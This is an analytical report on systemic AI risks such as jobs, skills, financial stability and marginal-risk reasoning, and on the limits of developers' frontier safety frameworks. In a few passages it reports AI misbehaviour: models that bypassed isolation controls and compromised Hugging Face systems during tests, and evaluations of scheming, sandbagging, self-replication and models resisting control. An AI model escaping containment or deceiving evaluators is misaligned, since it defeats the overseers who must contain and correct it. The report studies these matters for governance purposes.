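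Chatbots may also harm users' mental health. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI figures suggesting that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 490,000 people, show possible signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Some of them would have had a crisis anyway, and people with existing problems tend to use chatbots more. Some studies of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional conversation, have found more loneliness, while others have found less or no measurable effect. As with flattery, these harms become systemic only if they spread beyond the people directly affected.

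### Three financial risks

AI could threaten financial stability through cyberattacks, automated trading or a crash in AI investments. These risks have different causes, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

For cyberattacks, researchers have mostly measured what models can do. Qiao and colleagues report that advanced models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own in tests on networks without active defences. As of July 2026, they could not complete a full attack on a well-defended target without human help. That may change, since newer models are getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same ability helps banks find and repair flaws first, so the net effect depends partly on whether attackers or defenders move faster.

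An attack on one bank would usually harm only that bank. It becomes systemic if it disables one of the few suppliers that many banks rely on, or if customers lose confidence in other banks. The CrowdStrike outage gives a rough sense of scale, although it was an accident. Its estimated cost to large US companies was about 0.02% of the country's annual output. An attack that stopped payments for a week could cost far more, but there is no comparable event to base an estimate on.

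The best evidence on automated trading comes from simulations like Wang and Saxena's, in which AI traders nearly doubled a fall in prices. In the flash crash of 2010, share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, which suggests that a sudden fall need not do lasting damage. A fall would be more dangerous if it lasted long enough to force indebted funds to sell, as in the leverage example in the previous section.

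An investment crash could be the largest of the three. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues. Suppose investors spend $1,000 billion on data centres that turn out to be worth half that (again, the numbers are invented). If they used only their own money, they lose $500 billion and no one else loses money directly. If they put in $300 billion and borrowed the other $700 billion, they lose all $300 billion and the lenders lose $200 billion.

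The losses to lenders can then spread further. Suppose all the lenders are banks that must hold $8 of their own money for every $100 they lend. A bank that loses $1 of its own money, and cannot replace it, has to reduce its lending by $12.50. Losses of $200 billion could therefore force banks to cut their lending by up to $2,500 billion, including loans to shops and home buyers with no connection to AI. The cut would be smaller if banks held more of their own money than required or could raise more from shareholders, or if some of the lenders were pension funds that can absorb a loss without lending less.

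History also suggests that debt matters more than how far share prices fall. US share prices roughly halved after the internet boom ended in 2000, but the recession that followed was mild. They fell slightly more in 2007–09, when banks lost heavily on mortgage debt, and the recession was the worst since the 1930s. A crash would not show that AI was dangerous or useless, since railways and the internet both changed the economy after their investors lost large sums.

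### Why the estimates differ so much

Researchers can't observe the same economy without AI, so they have to use substitutes. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US used an old trend, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used less exposed occupations, and Humlum and Vestergaard used workers and firms that had not adopted chatbots. Each substitute can mislead, because trends change for other reasons, people move between occupations, and firms without AI compete with firms that have it. This is a particular problem for systemic risk, because comparing firms detects less of an effect the more it spreads from one firm to another.

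Most studies also measure exposure instead of actual use. Clerks at two hospitals may be equally exposed even though only one hospital has bought an AI system. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* observes that standard employment statistics may not capture new kinds of work well. This makes the jobs that AI removes easier to count than the ones it creates.

Too few sudden crises have occurred to estimate their probability. Suppose the chance of a financial crisis caused by AI were one in five every year. The chance of four years passing without one would still be 41% (0.8⁴). The lack of such a crisis since ChatGPT's release therefore doesn't show whether the risk is very high or negligible. It is even weaker evidence about future risk, because the technology and its uses have changed so much in that time.

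Counting smaller incidents helps only a little to estimate systemic risks. Qiao and colleagues report that an OECD database contains about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards for 2025, up from about 2,700 in 2024, and that the count for the first eight months of 2026 already exceeds the 2025 total. The database collects media reports, so the number can rise because journalists write more about AI. It is also unlikely to register slow changes, such as a company hiring two trainees instead of six, because they don't make the news the way a deepfake fraud does.

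Qiao and colleagues also compare the severity of five groups of risk. They judge crime, false information and failures in critical systems to be the most pressing at present. For the group that includes employment and education, they find that harm is limited now but builds up over time. For catastrophic risks such as loss of control over AI, they find limited real-world exposure but potentially severe consequences. These qualitative judgements have no scores or probabilities, and they mix current harm with possible future harm. A low rating for employment today does not rule out a very large effect in ten years.

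Finally, people adapt, which can reduce a harm but also hide it. Students may move away from subjects that AI threatens. Such shifts have usually taken a few years, but a Goldman Sachs analysis suggests that this one may be happening faster, according to Fortune (2026). However, the Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign of students avoiding degrees exposed to AI. If students did abandon accounting, the employment figures would improve because fewer accounting graduates would be out of work, but the shortage of experienced accountants ten years later would be worse.

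### The evidence compared

In the table, confidence is how well the evidence supports the stated size of each risk and AI's part in it. A low rating does not mean that the risk is small.

| Risk | Best evidence | Size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer openings for young workers | US payroll records (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) and graduate records (Orr and colleagues) | 19% employment gap; 13% lower initial earnings for the most exposed majors | High that the gap exists, medium that AI contributes, low on AI's share |
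| Job losses across the economy | US payroll records; Danish survey and pay records (Humlum and Vestergaard) | No clear effect so far; forecasts range from minor to 10–20% unemployment | Medium up to mid-2026, low for later years |
| Loss of skill | School experiment (Qiao and colleagues) and clinical study (Bengio and colleagues) | 17% lower exam scores; 6% lower tumour detection | Medium for the people studied, low for society |
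| Outage or cyberattack at a shared supplier | Past outages and tests of what models can do | $5.4 billion for large US companies in the CrowdStrike outage; no good estimate for an AI-assisted attack | High that shared failures occur, low on the largest possible loss |
| AI trading | Market simulations | A 9.2% fall became 17.3% in one simulation; no measurement in live markets | Low |
| Crash in AI investments | Earlier investment booms | From a mild recession to a severe one, depending on debt | Medium on how it would spread, low on how likely it is |
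| Gradual disempowerment | Historical comparisons and theory | Not measured; potentially extreme | Very low |

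## What current frameworks say about systemic risks

The frameworks that AI developers write for their most capable models leave out most of the risks in the previous section. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, which could disable a supplier that many organisations share. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has one for job losses, lost skills, automated trading or a crash in AI investments. General standards for managing AI do include assessing its effects on society, but they largely leave each organisation to decide how to respond to the findings.

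### Which risks the developers include

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It is concerned with "severe harm", by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

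1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm reaches the level just described.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

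The loss of entry-level jobs could meet the severity criterion. If AI removed a million such jobs and each person affected earned $25,000 a year less for ten years, the lost earnings would total $250 billion, although employers' savings would offset some of that. The path to harm is plausible, and the scale is arguably new. But OpenAI's criteria exclude this risk, however large it is, because it fails the second criterion: testing a model can't show how many employers will stop hiring. The risk probably fails the fifth criterion too, since the losses build up slowly and governments could respond with retraining or income support.

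Few of the gradual harms that Kasirzadeh describes would clearly meet the fifth criterion. A permanent loss of human influence over governments and markets could meet it because the loss would be irremediable, but it would fail the second criterion because no test of a single model measures it.

OpenAI used to track persuasion too, but dropped it in the 2025 version, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company now deals with persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations. It also supported bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

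A year later, a related risk, harmful manipulation, reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. This framework also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company therefore has two lists of risks, and the one it wrote with regulators in mind is slightly longer than the one it chose itself.

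Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, for example by manipulating how an AI company trains its next model. The fourth covers AI that could automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

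Anthropic defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A collapse of the financial system would seem to qualify, but none of the four thresholds mentions one. The threshold for automated research comes closest to covering an effect on society as a whole, because it is based partly on concern about a rapid change in the global balance of power. For other risks, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, but the framework doesn't say what finding about employment, if any, would delay a model.

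The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that might resist human control, and harmful manipulation. The manipulation threshold applies to models that someone could use to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. This is closer to a societal harm than most of what Anthropic and OpenAI track. But the threshold still treats the harm as something one model does to the people who talk to it, so it would not cover millions of people slowly coming to rely on similar models for their opinions.

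### What a company will do alone

Anthropic's first policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the paused developer could no longer do safety research on the newest models.

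Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ little for known chemical and biological weapons. The company promises to keep its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and expects these to meet its recommendation. The differences are much larger for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even a powerful state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. For itself, it plans ambitious security projects, fuller records of its AI development, more testing and outside review, and it says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

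An appendix adds promises that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. This last case is the most likely, because several developers are releasing models of similar ability within weeks of each other.

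One part of the policy does cover the industry as a whole. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk, but goes ahead partly because other companies would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The decision also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, not just from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

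OpenAI has a similar clause about marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents a full race to the bottom, but it makes the least careful competitor the reference point. A company with filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests could in principle let that fall to 91% if a rival's stop 90%. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

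Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. The company says its own adoption of these safeguards may depend on what other developers do.

For these reasons, the companies ask for government action. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments, with countries harmonising their standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. To keep the pace of development safe, it proposes combining collective action by the leading companies with government measures that change their incentives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace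 the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly separates principles for legislation from steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

These are admissions that no developer controls the total risk, but in the companies' frameworks they apply only to risks that already have thresholds. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's includes industry-wide recommendations for keeping enough junior accountants in training, or for how many hospitals should depend on one model.

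### Two reasons for setting systemic risks aside

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, explains more fully why it leaves out systemic risks. It sorts risks into misuse, misalignment (a model knowingly acting against its developer's wishes), mistakes and structural risks, a term it uses much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and sets structural risks aside because the category is very large, each risk tends to need its own approach, and many need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create.

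That limit is reasonable for a paper about technical methods but less so for a whole company, since a developer also chooses prices, customers and release dates, and has data on how people use its models.

*ASTRA*, an Indian framework (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), counts something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A biased lending model qualifies because better training data might help, and a model that makes malicious deepfakes qualifies because the developer could add safeguards. *ASTRA* places labour market disruption, "cognitive atrophy" and digital addiction in a separate category of systemic risks, which it treats as beyond its technical scope even though it ranks them among the most serious threats from AI.

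The test works well for employment. A new version that makes fewer bookkeeping errors would, if anything, replace more bookkeepers. It works less well for digital addiction. A developer could release a chatbot that flatters its users less or encourages them to take breaks, so under the test, addiction would count as a safety risk. The test also doesn't separate systemic risks from other risks. If every hospital in a region uses the same model, and it misjudges one kind of chest pain, the harm is systemic, but a corrected version would fix the problem everywhere at once.

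ASTRA also raises a systemic concern about India's dependence on foreign suppliers. Aggarwal and colleagues want lists of AI risks to track this dependence, since heavy reliance on them for identity checks or payments makes essential services fragile. The concern is sound, but a new model could not remove it, so it has no obvious place in a framework that otherwise considers only what a new model can fix.

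### Frameworks that do mention society

AI45Lab goes further than the American developers by making systemic risk one of four domains in SafeWork-F1, beside misuse, loss of control and accidents. Its tests cover seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical knowledge
- persuasion and manipulation
- scheming, such as dishonesty under pressure or deliberately doing badly in a test
- AI research outside intended control
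- self-replication
- fraud by several agents working together

Most of these tests measure what one model can do or tends to do. The clearest exception is the test for fraud by several agents, which depends on how agents interact in a simulated society. The persuasion test also has some bearing on public opinion. None of the seven tests measures the mismatch between technology and institutions that AI45Lab gives as the source of systemic risk. A model could do well on all seven and still take over the simple tasks that a profession uses to train its juniors. To detect that, AI45Lab would have to study the profession as well as the model.

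Some general standards start from the effects on people instead of from the model. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lists harm to the global financial system, supply chains and the environment among the harms organisations should consider. Under the framework, organisations should also describe an AI system's likely effects on communities and society. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI adds risks at the "ecosystem" level, beyond any single system or organisation, such as algorithmic monoculture and effects on labour markets. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST does not say how much risk is acceptable.

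ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about procedure. It requires organisations to assess what their AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, and to document the result. Unlike with ISO 31000, an independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Certification shows only that the organisation has a working management system, so its AI systems could still have large effects on society. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, also covers effects on society.

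If the pharmacy chain from the first section applies ISO/IEC 42001, it might write that its website assistant could lead customers to rely less on pharmacists, and that it will keep a telephone line open. That is a sensible answer for one product, but if 40 other chains write the same thing, nobody has the job of reading all 41 assessments and asking whether the country will still have enough pharmacists. The chain also can't easily find out how many of the others depend on the same suppliers. Ziosi and colleagues found that there is no standard inventory of components, but even that would show the chain only its own dependencies.

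Qiao and colleagues include "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" among their five groups. For harms that could be widespread and irreversible, they recommend tests before release and thresholds fixed in advance, as in the developers' frameworks. For harms that accumulate slowly, such as those to employment and education, they recommend continuous monitoring and early adjustment. Monitoring partly answers OpenAI's objection about measurability, because it does not require a test that predicts the harm before release.

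Qiao and colleagues also think that each party's responsibility should depend on its actual control over models and their uses, its access to information and its ability to respond. That would leave much of the work on employment to governments. Their survey suggests that governments aren't ready for some of the related tasks. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI. Systemic risks that developers leave to public institutions may therefore go unmanaged.

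### How firm the commitments are

Company frameworks commit companies to less than they may appear to, even for the risks they include. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the documents of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI developers' risk management. Each of the 780 scores comes with reasons, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

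Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. An imaginary company that adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, which the team called the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
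| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can copy arrangements that other industries already use. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Even the best scores for analysing risks were low, which is harder to fix because no company has a very good method for others to copy. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

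Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. This is a problem for the whole approach, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body quoted by Stelling and colleagues, describes the special challenge for such frameworks as "preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". Most companies instead work from fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. However, higher scores on this criterion would not necessarily mean that frameworks covered systemic risks. In the study, this criterion mainly covers open-ended red teaming, in which testers search a model for dangers that nobody has listed. Testers could do this for months without learning about effects outside the model, such as accounting firms no longer hiring trainees.

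The scores measure what companies have written, which may be more or less than what they do. They depend more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is, and they involve judgement. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by some of SaferAI's own researchers, so a company with a different idea of good risk management could object to it. Cohere came last even though its practice of rating likelihood and severity in context is arguably closer to real risk assessment than a list of capability thresholds. Still, the median score is only 18%, so moderate changes to the criteria would be unlikely to produce a good result.

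Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. A debatable example is OpenAI, which had previously pledged not to release any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The 2025 version allows the release of a model with "High" capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI explained that it had not used the labels "low" and "medium" in practice. Some experts praised the new version's clearer categories, while others were worried. The new rule ties release more closely to safeguards, but the word "sufficiently" gives OpenAI more discretion.

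Anthropic made its largest change after the study, so its 34% score does not reflect that change. The 2026 version dropped the original, unconditional promise to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. It added regular risk reports, which outside reviewers must examine when the reports cover the most capable models and leave out important information. The score could now be higher or lower, depending on how one weighs a firm promise against more information. Both companies publish a log of changes with their reasons, so readers can at least debate them.

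### The case for a narrow scope

If a framework tries to cover every risk, its requirements may not be enforced. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the most important measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and it writes separate documents for legal duties that go further. OpenAI set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention proportional to their size. Both companies deal with lesser harms in other ways.

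The argument is strongest for thresholds that can stop a release. Suppose OpenAI added a threshold for effects on employment, and a new model reached it because it could do most of a junior accountant's work. The obvious safeguard would be to make the model refuse bookkeeping tasks, but customers would then buy a competitor's model. OpenAI could hold back a useful product, which would have almost no effect on jobs, or ignore its own threshold. If managers got used to ignoring the employment threshold, they might find it easier to ignore the one for biological weapons.

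A narrow threshold can change what a developer does. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), preliminary evidence in August 2026 suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. It also required closer monitoring of Astra whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A general promise to consider the effects on society seems unlikely to lead to measures this demanding.

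The threshold was only part of the reason. Shortly before, during tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The framework also calls for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was at that level, and some training continued under stricter controls. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had followed its framework exactly, a difficulty Stelling and colleagues describe.

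OpenAI concluded that it needed "a broader approach" than the current framework, meaning better monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. The framework may therefore soon cover more of a model's development without covering more kinds of harm.

The argument for narrow scope is weaker for the parts of a framework that do not trigger action. A company can study how its models affect hiring and publish the results without promising to stop a release or weakening its threshold for biological weapons. A narrow framework also does more damage when others treat it as a complete account of the risks. GovAI notes that several laws already build on company frameworks. If a developer leaves out employment to keep its framework short, legislators who copy its list of risks will leave it out too.

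## The argument that one organisation cannot manage a systemic risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all concede that some risks depend on what other developers do. Critics of company risk management go further. Their case has five premises:

1. A company cannot see the whole system in which its models do harm.
2. Risks that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable one.
3. Companies often judge a new model by the risk it adds, which hides how much the total has grown.
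4. Most of the costs fall on other people, and a company that holds back alone may lose ground without reducing the harm.
5. A company lacks the standing to decide how much risk society should accept.

A strong conclusion from these premises is that company risk management is the wrong tool for systemic risks and may even make matters worse by reassuring people. One could also draw the weaker conclusion that it helps but leaves much of the work to others.

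### What a company can see

Developers assess a model early, but many of its consequences emerge only after other companies have built it into products and large numbers of people use them. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as largely voluntary and fragmented, with few common standards. Companies know even less about each other. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will often lack the information to tell whether its promises about competitors apply.

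But nobody else sees the whole system either, and a large developer sees parts of it that no regulator does. It can find out how many customers use its model for bookkeeping, how fast that number is growing, and whether they hand over whole tasks or ask for help with single steps. A statistics office learns about changes in employment later, and usually doesn't learn which AI tools employers use. Only a company with access to the conversations could have produced OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional attachment or an acute crisis.

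But a developer's usage data can be ambiguous and incomplete. Suppose an accounting firm's requests to one developer rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a month. The firm may have stopped hiring trainees, won new clients or switched from another developer, and the requests could look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone would need the firm's payroll and the other developers' data. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer doesn't see their requests.

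In these cases the relevant information is scattered, but someone could bring it together. A public body that combined usage data from five developers with payroll records could learn things that none of the five could learn alone. It would still need the developers to collect the usage data, so the fact that each developer has a limited view supports only the weak conclusion.

### How acceptable risks add up

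Suppose ten developers each accept a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe (the number is invented). If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

In one year: 1 − 0.999^10 = 1.0%

In ten years: 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill one person in 100. Each developer then exposes an average person to a one in 100,000 chance of death per year. British nuclear inspectors might tolerate that risk if the operator could not reasonably reduce it. The combined risk from all ten developers is about one in 10,000, which is the inspectors' limit for a whole nuclear site, even though no developer has exceeded its own limit.

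Adding up each developer's risk can overstate the total, as *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post that criticises how AI companies reason about risk, acknowledges in a footnote. One reason is that developers use similar technology. If all ten rely on the same training method and the danger lies in that method, they will tend to fail together or not at all. In the extreme case, the chance of a catastrophe is the same as for one developer, 0.1% a year or 1% over ten years. Shared failures made things worse for the ten hospitals because ten outages at once do more harm than ten separate ones, but a second global catastrophe at the same time as the first might add little harm.

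The other reason is that two developers may each do something that would have been enough on its own to cause the disaster. This overlap matters a great deal when the risks are large, but it is negligible when each is one in 1,000. A comment on the post gives the example of developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. Whichever system comes first decides the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Adding the risks might also understate the total, as the footnote mentions, because more developers may mean fiercer competition, and each may then take greater risks.

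A company could account for other developers when it sets its own risk limit, much as the Concorde regulators divided a total among 100 possible failures. If it thinks society should accept a yearly risk of one in 1,000 from all developers together, and it counts ten of them, it can limit itself to one in 10,000 without anyone's agreement. But if the other nine each stay at one in 1,000, the total risk falls only from about 1% to about 0.9%. Dividing a total works well only if someone can hold all ten developers to their shares.

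Companies also have trouble adding up their own risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks usually assess each risk separately and give little or no guidance on how to combine them. Other industries sometimes accept a new risk if they have reduced another by at least as much. Such comparisons are hard for AI, because there is no obvious way to weigh deaths, discrimination and lost jobs against each other.

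### Growth that marginal risk hides

Any estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) define a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They find that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

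The table shows what happens if every release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

If each release raises the risk by 5%, then after 20 releases the risk is 1.05^20, or about 2.65, times what it was at the start. One company with two releases a year would take ten years to reach that level. Ten such companies would reach it in one year if each used the most dangerous model on the market as its baseline. The forum post adds that a developer can get almost any increase past such a test by taking smaller steps. A model that adds 20% would fail a 5% limit, but four releases that each add 4.7% would pass and together add about 20%.

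There is still a good case for using marginal risk, because it measures what a decision would change. If ten free models already explain how to make a certain poison, an eleventh that refuses will inconvenience legitimate users, such as chemistry students, and stop almost nobody else. Marginal risk may also be the only kind that anyone can measure. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. They often cannot tell how many errors either process makes, because the correct answers are unknown, expensive to obtain or available only years later, but they may still be able to compare the two. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also describes marginal risk as a sensible approach in general.

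Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be, overall, at least as safe as the existing one. Under that rule, the risk per system does not grow as new systems arrive. The growth in the table comes from allowing a small increase and then raising the baseline to include it. A fixed baseline prevents this, and Anthropic already uses one in its threshold for new biological weapons, which compares what a well-funded team could do using a new model with what it could do using the best models of 2023.

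Competitors' models are a more troublesome baseline. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a clause about relaxing its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. To use such a clause properly, a company must establish that the other model is as dangerous as its own and less well protected, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. This is difficult because it can be hard for a company to assess even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed one of its thresholds.

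Even with perfect information, total risk would stay the same only if would-be attackers knew about the riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. They also quote Meta's February 2025 framework, under which a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If this rule is taken literally, two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither would be critical, because an attacker could always use the other one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

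Companies could correct most of these faults themselves by naming a fixed baseline and reporting the total increase since then. Alaga and Chen recommend that companies at least state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. However, a company can't undo the part of the increase that comes from its competitors.

### Competition and the cost of holding back

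If a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon, the harm falls on society rather than the developer. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) compares this to pollution and recommends learning from how environmental assessors weigh different types of harm. A company that bears little of the harm has little financial reason to prevent it, and even a company that wants to prevent it may be unable to.

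Suppose the five companies from the first section each have a fifth of the market for models that do a junior accountant's work, and one of them withdraws its model to protect trainees. If nine tenths of its customers move to the other four, the number of lost trainee posts falls by only 2% (one fifth of one tenth), and the company loses all its income from the product. If all five withdrew, the loss of trainee posts would stop.

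Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators. They have an interest in saying so, since it excuses their companies from expensive restraint. But GovAI, which criticised several of Anthropic's changes, agrees that the problem is real. It also reports that the strict promises in Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company an incentive not to announce that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have required very costly safeguards or a pause.

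GovAI does not think competition excuses every missing commitment. It suggests that Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Competition is a good explanation for the lack of commitments as demanding as a pause, but these two measures would burden the company much less, so it explains their absence poorly.

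The kind of harm also matters, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers too. Another comment on the forum post argues that if each project is dangerous enough, no developer would want to go first, and their problem resembles what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, and none wants to leave as long as the others stay. Such developers mainly need assurance that their competitors will hold back too. The accounting companies need more than assurance, because each earns more by selling its model whatever the others do.

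Defenders of company risk management reply that liability, reputation and a leader's example can all reward restraint.

Williams and colleagues illustrate liability with a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working there, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable. A developer that weakened its safeguards because a competitor had done so might also be held liable, particularly if its own framework had already described the danger. However, someone has to sue, and a graduate who never gets a job in accounting can't show which employer would have hired her, let alone which model was used in her place. Liability may also discourage companies from writing down risks, because those records could later be used against them in court.

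A reputation for safety can bring customers, partners, skilled staff and influence over future rules. This incentive works best when the buyer would suffer from the harm. A hospital has good reason to pay more for a model that rarely fails, but an employer has little reason to pay extra to preserve training posts at other firms.

There is some evidence that one company's example can influence others. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, according to GovAI. Anthropic now also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to introduce, which could raise standards. But a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as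 watermarking AI-generated content, and worst on protecting their models from theft. Examples can also lower standards, and GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

All three replies are much weaker for job losses than for dangerous errors in a medical product. People who lose their jobs can't easily sue, the buyers of the AI don't bear the harm, and no cheap safeguard exists for other developers to copy.

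### Who may accept a risk for everyone else

As Ziosi and colleagues note, the FAA, rather than the manufacturer, sets the limit on how often an aircraft may fail catastrophically. AI developers mostly set their own limits. In its risk reports, for instance, Anthropic explains whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify their risks.

Better calculations would not fully solve this problem. Suppose a model saves businesses $10 billion a year in accounting costs and costs would-be accountants $4 billion in lost earnings. The total is positive, but the gains and losses go to different people, and neither group chose the developer to decide between them. The regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal list four qualities that rule-making needs: independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to carry it out. Developers have technical expertise and capacity,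 but they are not independent, because their own profits are at stake, and they represent few people beyond their investors, staff and customers.

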